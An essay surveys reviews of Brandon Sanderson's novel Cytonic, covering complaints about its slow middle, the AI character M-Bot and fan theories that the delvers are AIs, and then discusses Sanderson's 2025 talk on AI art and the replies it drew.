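Readers who bought *Cytonic* in 2021 had to wait two more years to see the delvers recover, and many thought the book itself was slow to advance the story. The reviewer in Novel Notions' *Book Review* (2023) had heard since its publication that the book was bad, and pointed to an unusually sharp drop in average Goodreads rating from *Starsight* to *Cytonic*. The review still gave it three and a half stars out of five. Penguin Random House advertises *Skyward* as a *New York Times* bestselling series, but that label applies to the series as a whole.

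### The slow middle

Reviewers of *Cytonic* often use the word "filler". Kinsella (2022), in *CYTONIC by Brandon Sanderson (BOOK REVIEW)* for the website Fantasy Hive, applied it to a lot of the novel. She found the stakes low and the journey drawn out, and it was the first Sanderson book she had read that felt too long. Mogsy, in *#SciFiMonth YA Weekend*, had loved the speed of *Starsight* and thought *Cytonic* read like a side quest. 17th Shard's *Cytonic Spoiler-Free Review* described the book as a sidequest with another sidequest inside it, and predicted that it would be divisive.

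The Novel Notions reviewer puts *Cytonic* at 115,000 words, shorter than *Skyward* (about 141,000) and *Starsight* (about 136,000). But the war hardly progresses while Spensa is away, and the reviewer thought the pirates were there to pad the book out. Anyone who also read the three novellas, another 181,000 words, had read almost 300,000 words in which the main story barely advanced.

Sanderson also introduced a new set of companions for the third book in a row. Moreaux, in *Parents' Guide to Cytonic*, a Common Sense Media review, thought this was a lot to expect of readers. Whitney and Vest found it hard to bond with the pirates because they knew Spensa would leave them. Whitney was also unsure about Hesho's return, since it meant nobody important had died in the first fight with a delver.

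Whitney and Vest reviewed the book for Tor.com, but they were also beta readers for Sanderson, volunteers who comment on his drafts. Their praise therefore deserves less weight than a stranger's would, though their complaints may deserve more. Whitney thought the story stalled several times. The pair suggest that the uneven pace may be meant to reinforce how Spensa loses her sense of time in the nowhere, though a reader could still be bored by it.

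Kirkus's review of *Cytonic* (2021) gives a different reason for the slow pace, calling the novel "a bit too heavy on character development to fly at speed". Earlier, though, the review seems to make the opposite complaint, that all the space opera deadens the characters' efforts to work out who they are. M-Bot's new emotions are one of its examples.

Reviewers liked the ending better. Fantasy Literature's review describes "a major detour" that becomes fascinating once the twists arrive and the pieces start to fit. The 17th Shard reviewer, who had hated the last few pages of *Starsight*, liked this ending enough to rank *Cytonic* above it. Spensa learns what the delvers are in these chapters, so some of the readers who were bored by the pirates enjoyed the history of an AI. Mogsy also enjoyed the revelations but warned that so much information arrives near the end that it is easy to get lost.

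According to Novel Notions, Sanderson called *Cytonic* one of the two hardest books he had ever written, and said it took a lot out of him to feel satisfied with it.

Even the disappointed reviewers tended to praise Spensa's development. Kinsella especially liked that Spensa learns she is allowed to stop, and that keeping some of her life for herself doesn't make her a bad person. Kinsella found this refreshing because the world so often teaches women to give until they have nothing left. That lesson is a little at odds with the climax, where M-Bot and Chet give up everything they have so that Spensa can get home.

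### M-Bot, and the villain he didn't become

Most reviewers who mention M-Bot like him, though not all for the same reason. Mogsy sees him and Chet as comic relief while Spensa explores. In *A review by novelheartbeat*, the reviewer felt let down by the novel without being able to say why, but called M-Bot "hilarious" and his struggle with emotions "endearing". The Novel Notions reviewer has always thought M-Bot and Spensa are the best thing in the series, but suspects that a book so centred on them was bound to put some people off.

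Whitney takes M-Bot more seriously than most reviewers do. In the non-spoiler review they published before the book came out, she and Vest mostly talk about their hopes that Sanderson would repair him. Afterwards, Whitney called his growth a highlight. She thinks he finally answers his old question of whether he is alive by showing that he is "both alive and virtuous". "Virtuous" is easier to defend, because he clearly behaves well in the last battle. But good behaviour doesn't show whether there is anybody behind it, which is what he had been asking.

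Licklider, who gave the book eight out of ten, found the material about M-Bot and Doomslug the most interesting. He is the only one of these reviewers to compare M-Bot with the evil AIs common in fiction, and he credits Sanderson with deliberately avoiding that story. This is true of M-Bot but fits the whole novel less well, because the delvers descend from an AI that became self-aware, and they have destroyed planets. Sanderson does change the motive from malice to grief, and he lets the delvers recover in *Defiant*.

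Some fans had already guessed that the delvers were AIs. On 3 December 2019, a week after the release party for *Starsight*, ILuvHats (2019), then posting as Ooklidean Geometry, published a theory on 17th Shard. In *Starsight*, pilots practise fighting delvers inside a huge artificial maze. The Superiority believes that humans built it for training, and Spensa takes it for a delver's corpse. ILuvHats proposed that it was an unfinished delver built by humans. Humans had once hoped to use delvers as weapons, and he reasoned that they would have expected to control delvers they had designed themselves. If somebody had designed the delvers, he asked, what could they be except AI? This would also explain the ban on AI, which had always seemed to him out of place among the Superiority's precautions.

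ILuvHats then had to explain why the delvers hated living things. He suggested that they might have improved themselves so far beyond their original design that they lost what their makers had taught them, or that they might have misread an order and deleted what they knew about intelligent life. In either case, he thought, the first delver would have found itself alone in a vast emptiness and reproduced because it was lonely. He had most of the details wrong, including the human weapons programme and the idea that delvers are superintelligent, but he had guessed the lost memories and loneliness of Jason's AI two years early.

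He gave up the theory the same day, after reading a newly posted transcript of the release party. Sanderson's remark there that delvers already existed in Jason Write's time convinced him that humans couldn't have made them. His guess had been correct, since Jason himself built the AI that delvers descend from.

Other fans thought he had given up too soon. Jofwu pointed out that the remark ruled out only human makers, and that another species might have built the delvers. Sanderson had incorporated an unfinished story about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no alien life when it ought to be common, into the *Skyward* universe. Jofwu thought the delvers could explain the paradox, since they wipe out advanced civilisations and frighten the rest into keeping quiet. RShara, the fan who had asked Sanderson the question at the party, objected that such killer machines were too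 close to those in the video game *Mass Effect 3*.

Jofwu also predicted that M-Bot would become "a major antagonist", though not the villain, because M-Bot's relationship with Spensa was broken, he was confused, and he had gone past the limits that were supposed to make an AI safe. Another fan, Aon Tia, agreed. She had found it ominous when M-Bot and Spensa discussed whether people would fear an AI that could fly and copy itself, and she didn't think Spensa realised how upset M-Bot was.

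These readers were right that M-Bot is furious and that he would break every limit they listed. They expected his anger to become dangerous once he broke those limits, as they would have learned to from most stories about AI. But the worst he does to Spensa is hit her on the head with a grabber arm. Aon Tia also wondered whether the nowhere might make him grow, which is closer to what happens.

### The talk on AI art

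Sanderson discussed real AI at length four years after *Cytonic* came out. He launched *Tailored Realities* on 4 December 2025 at Dragonsteel Nexus, his fan convention in Salt Lake City, as Deseret News' *What’s going to be the next big thing in sci-fi and fantasy?* (2025) reported. At the launch he gave a talk about AI and art, and he published the text the following January as *The Hidden Cost of AI Art* (Sanderson, 2026). In it, he asks why he dislikes AI art so strongly, and at the start he isn't confident that he has a good reason. He thinks the film critic Roger Ebert was wrong to declare that video games could never be art, and worries that he is now making the same mistake about something new.

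Sanderson considers the usual objections to AI and finds that they don't explain his reaction. Its economic and environmental effects concern him, but he would still have a problem with AI that used few resources. He thinks it was unethical for companies to train their models the way they did on artists' work, but a model trained on no copyrighted work would bother him too. He doesn't object to every machine that replaces a person. In the American legend of John Henry, a railway worker beats a steam-powered drill and dies of the effort, and Sanderson admits that he would choose the drill. He also can't say that AI's results are always bad. He found an AI-generated country hit catchy, and when the novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test online, Sanderson couldn't tell which passage was by the fantasy writer Robin Hobb and which was by a machine.

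Sanderson finds it helpful to think about Data, a main character in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Data is an android without emotions who paints, writes poetry and tries to be a comedian because he wants to understand human beings. Sanderson has rooted for Data since he was young and says he would applaud if a real Data made art. So he asks himself, "Why do I empathize with Data yet not the AI large language models?"

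Sanderson's answer is that Data "wanted to grow". A language model can write a story about a death in the family as easily as a shopping list, and writing the story won't change the model. He limits the comparison to the language models that existed when he spoke, "at least the ones operating right now", so he leaves open the possibility of a machine that he would treat as he treats Data.

Sanderson began his first novel at 19, in longhand, in notebooks in Korea, and calls it "truly awful". He has no doubt that anyone in the audience could get a better book out of a current AI model. But writing that novel, and the failures that followed, taught him how to write *Elantris*, and he now sees a finished book as partly proof of the work of becoming someone who could write it. He argues that people who let a machine do the hard part lose the chance to change. He has been blunter about them elsewhere.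 Winter Is Coming's *Brandon Sanderson has 'a bone to pick' with AI 'artists'* quotes him telling them that however good their prompts are, "you aren't making the art".

Sanderson's argument about people is separate from his argument about machines, and it would hold even if the one about machines failed. If a model did grow by writing novels, the person who prompted it would still have learned very little. Data is relevant to whether the machine itself deserves any sympathy as an artist. Sanderson can be sure that Data wants to grow because the scriptwriters made him that way, though he doesn't mention this. A language model can also write that it wants to grow, and Sanderson doesn't explain how he would decide whether to believe it.

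The talk never mentions M-Bot, *Cytonic* or the *Skyward* series, so any link to the novel is the reader's inference. Sanderson finished drafting the novel nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, so he is unlikely to have had today's chatbots in mind when he wrote M-Bot or the delvers. It is still tempting to compare M-Bot with Data, since M-Bot tries things nobody asked him to try and changes as a result. The delvers erase whatever might make one of them different, so they look more like the machine in Sanderson's talk, which can't be changed by anything it makes.

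### Replies to the talk

The claim that making something never changes a model is true of a finished model writing a story on request. During training, though, developers have models produce answers, score the answers, and adjust the models accordingly.

Most of the disagreement was about what art is for. popcornflix, pigfender and others (2026) debated the talk at length in *Brandon Sanderson*, a thread on a forum for users of the writing program Scrivener. The user popcornflix respected Sanderson's sincerity but thought art exists mainly to communicate with an audience and move it, whatever it does for its maker. Someone else tried to reconcile the two views by calling the creator the first audience.

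Cal Newport, who writes about technology, also thinks of art as communication. In *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, he compares it to telepathy, because the artist uses a page or a canvas to pass a complex state of mind to somebody else. He concludes that reading a book by a language model is absurd. One of the forum's members started from much the same idea but defended AI art, arguing that a person with taste and a vision can direct a model as a film producer directs an art department. Newport expects the work to convey the mind of whatever wrote the sentences, while the forum member accepts a work that conveys the mind of the person who gave the instructions.

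Sanderson ends by telling his audience that they can win, because people decide what counts as art and need only say no to the machines. Newport liked this part best, since he is tired of essays that only predict disaster. pigfender didn't believe Sanderson, arguing that AI companies sell the feeling of being a creator, and that people who haven't even given up ultra-processed food won't give up that feeling for an argument about personal growth. Two of pigfender's colleagues had recently spent a day using AI to write a two-page paper on a subject they knew nothing about, and they were very proud of it even though it was useless.
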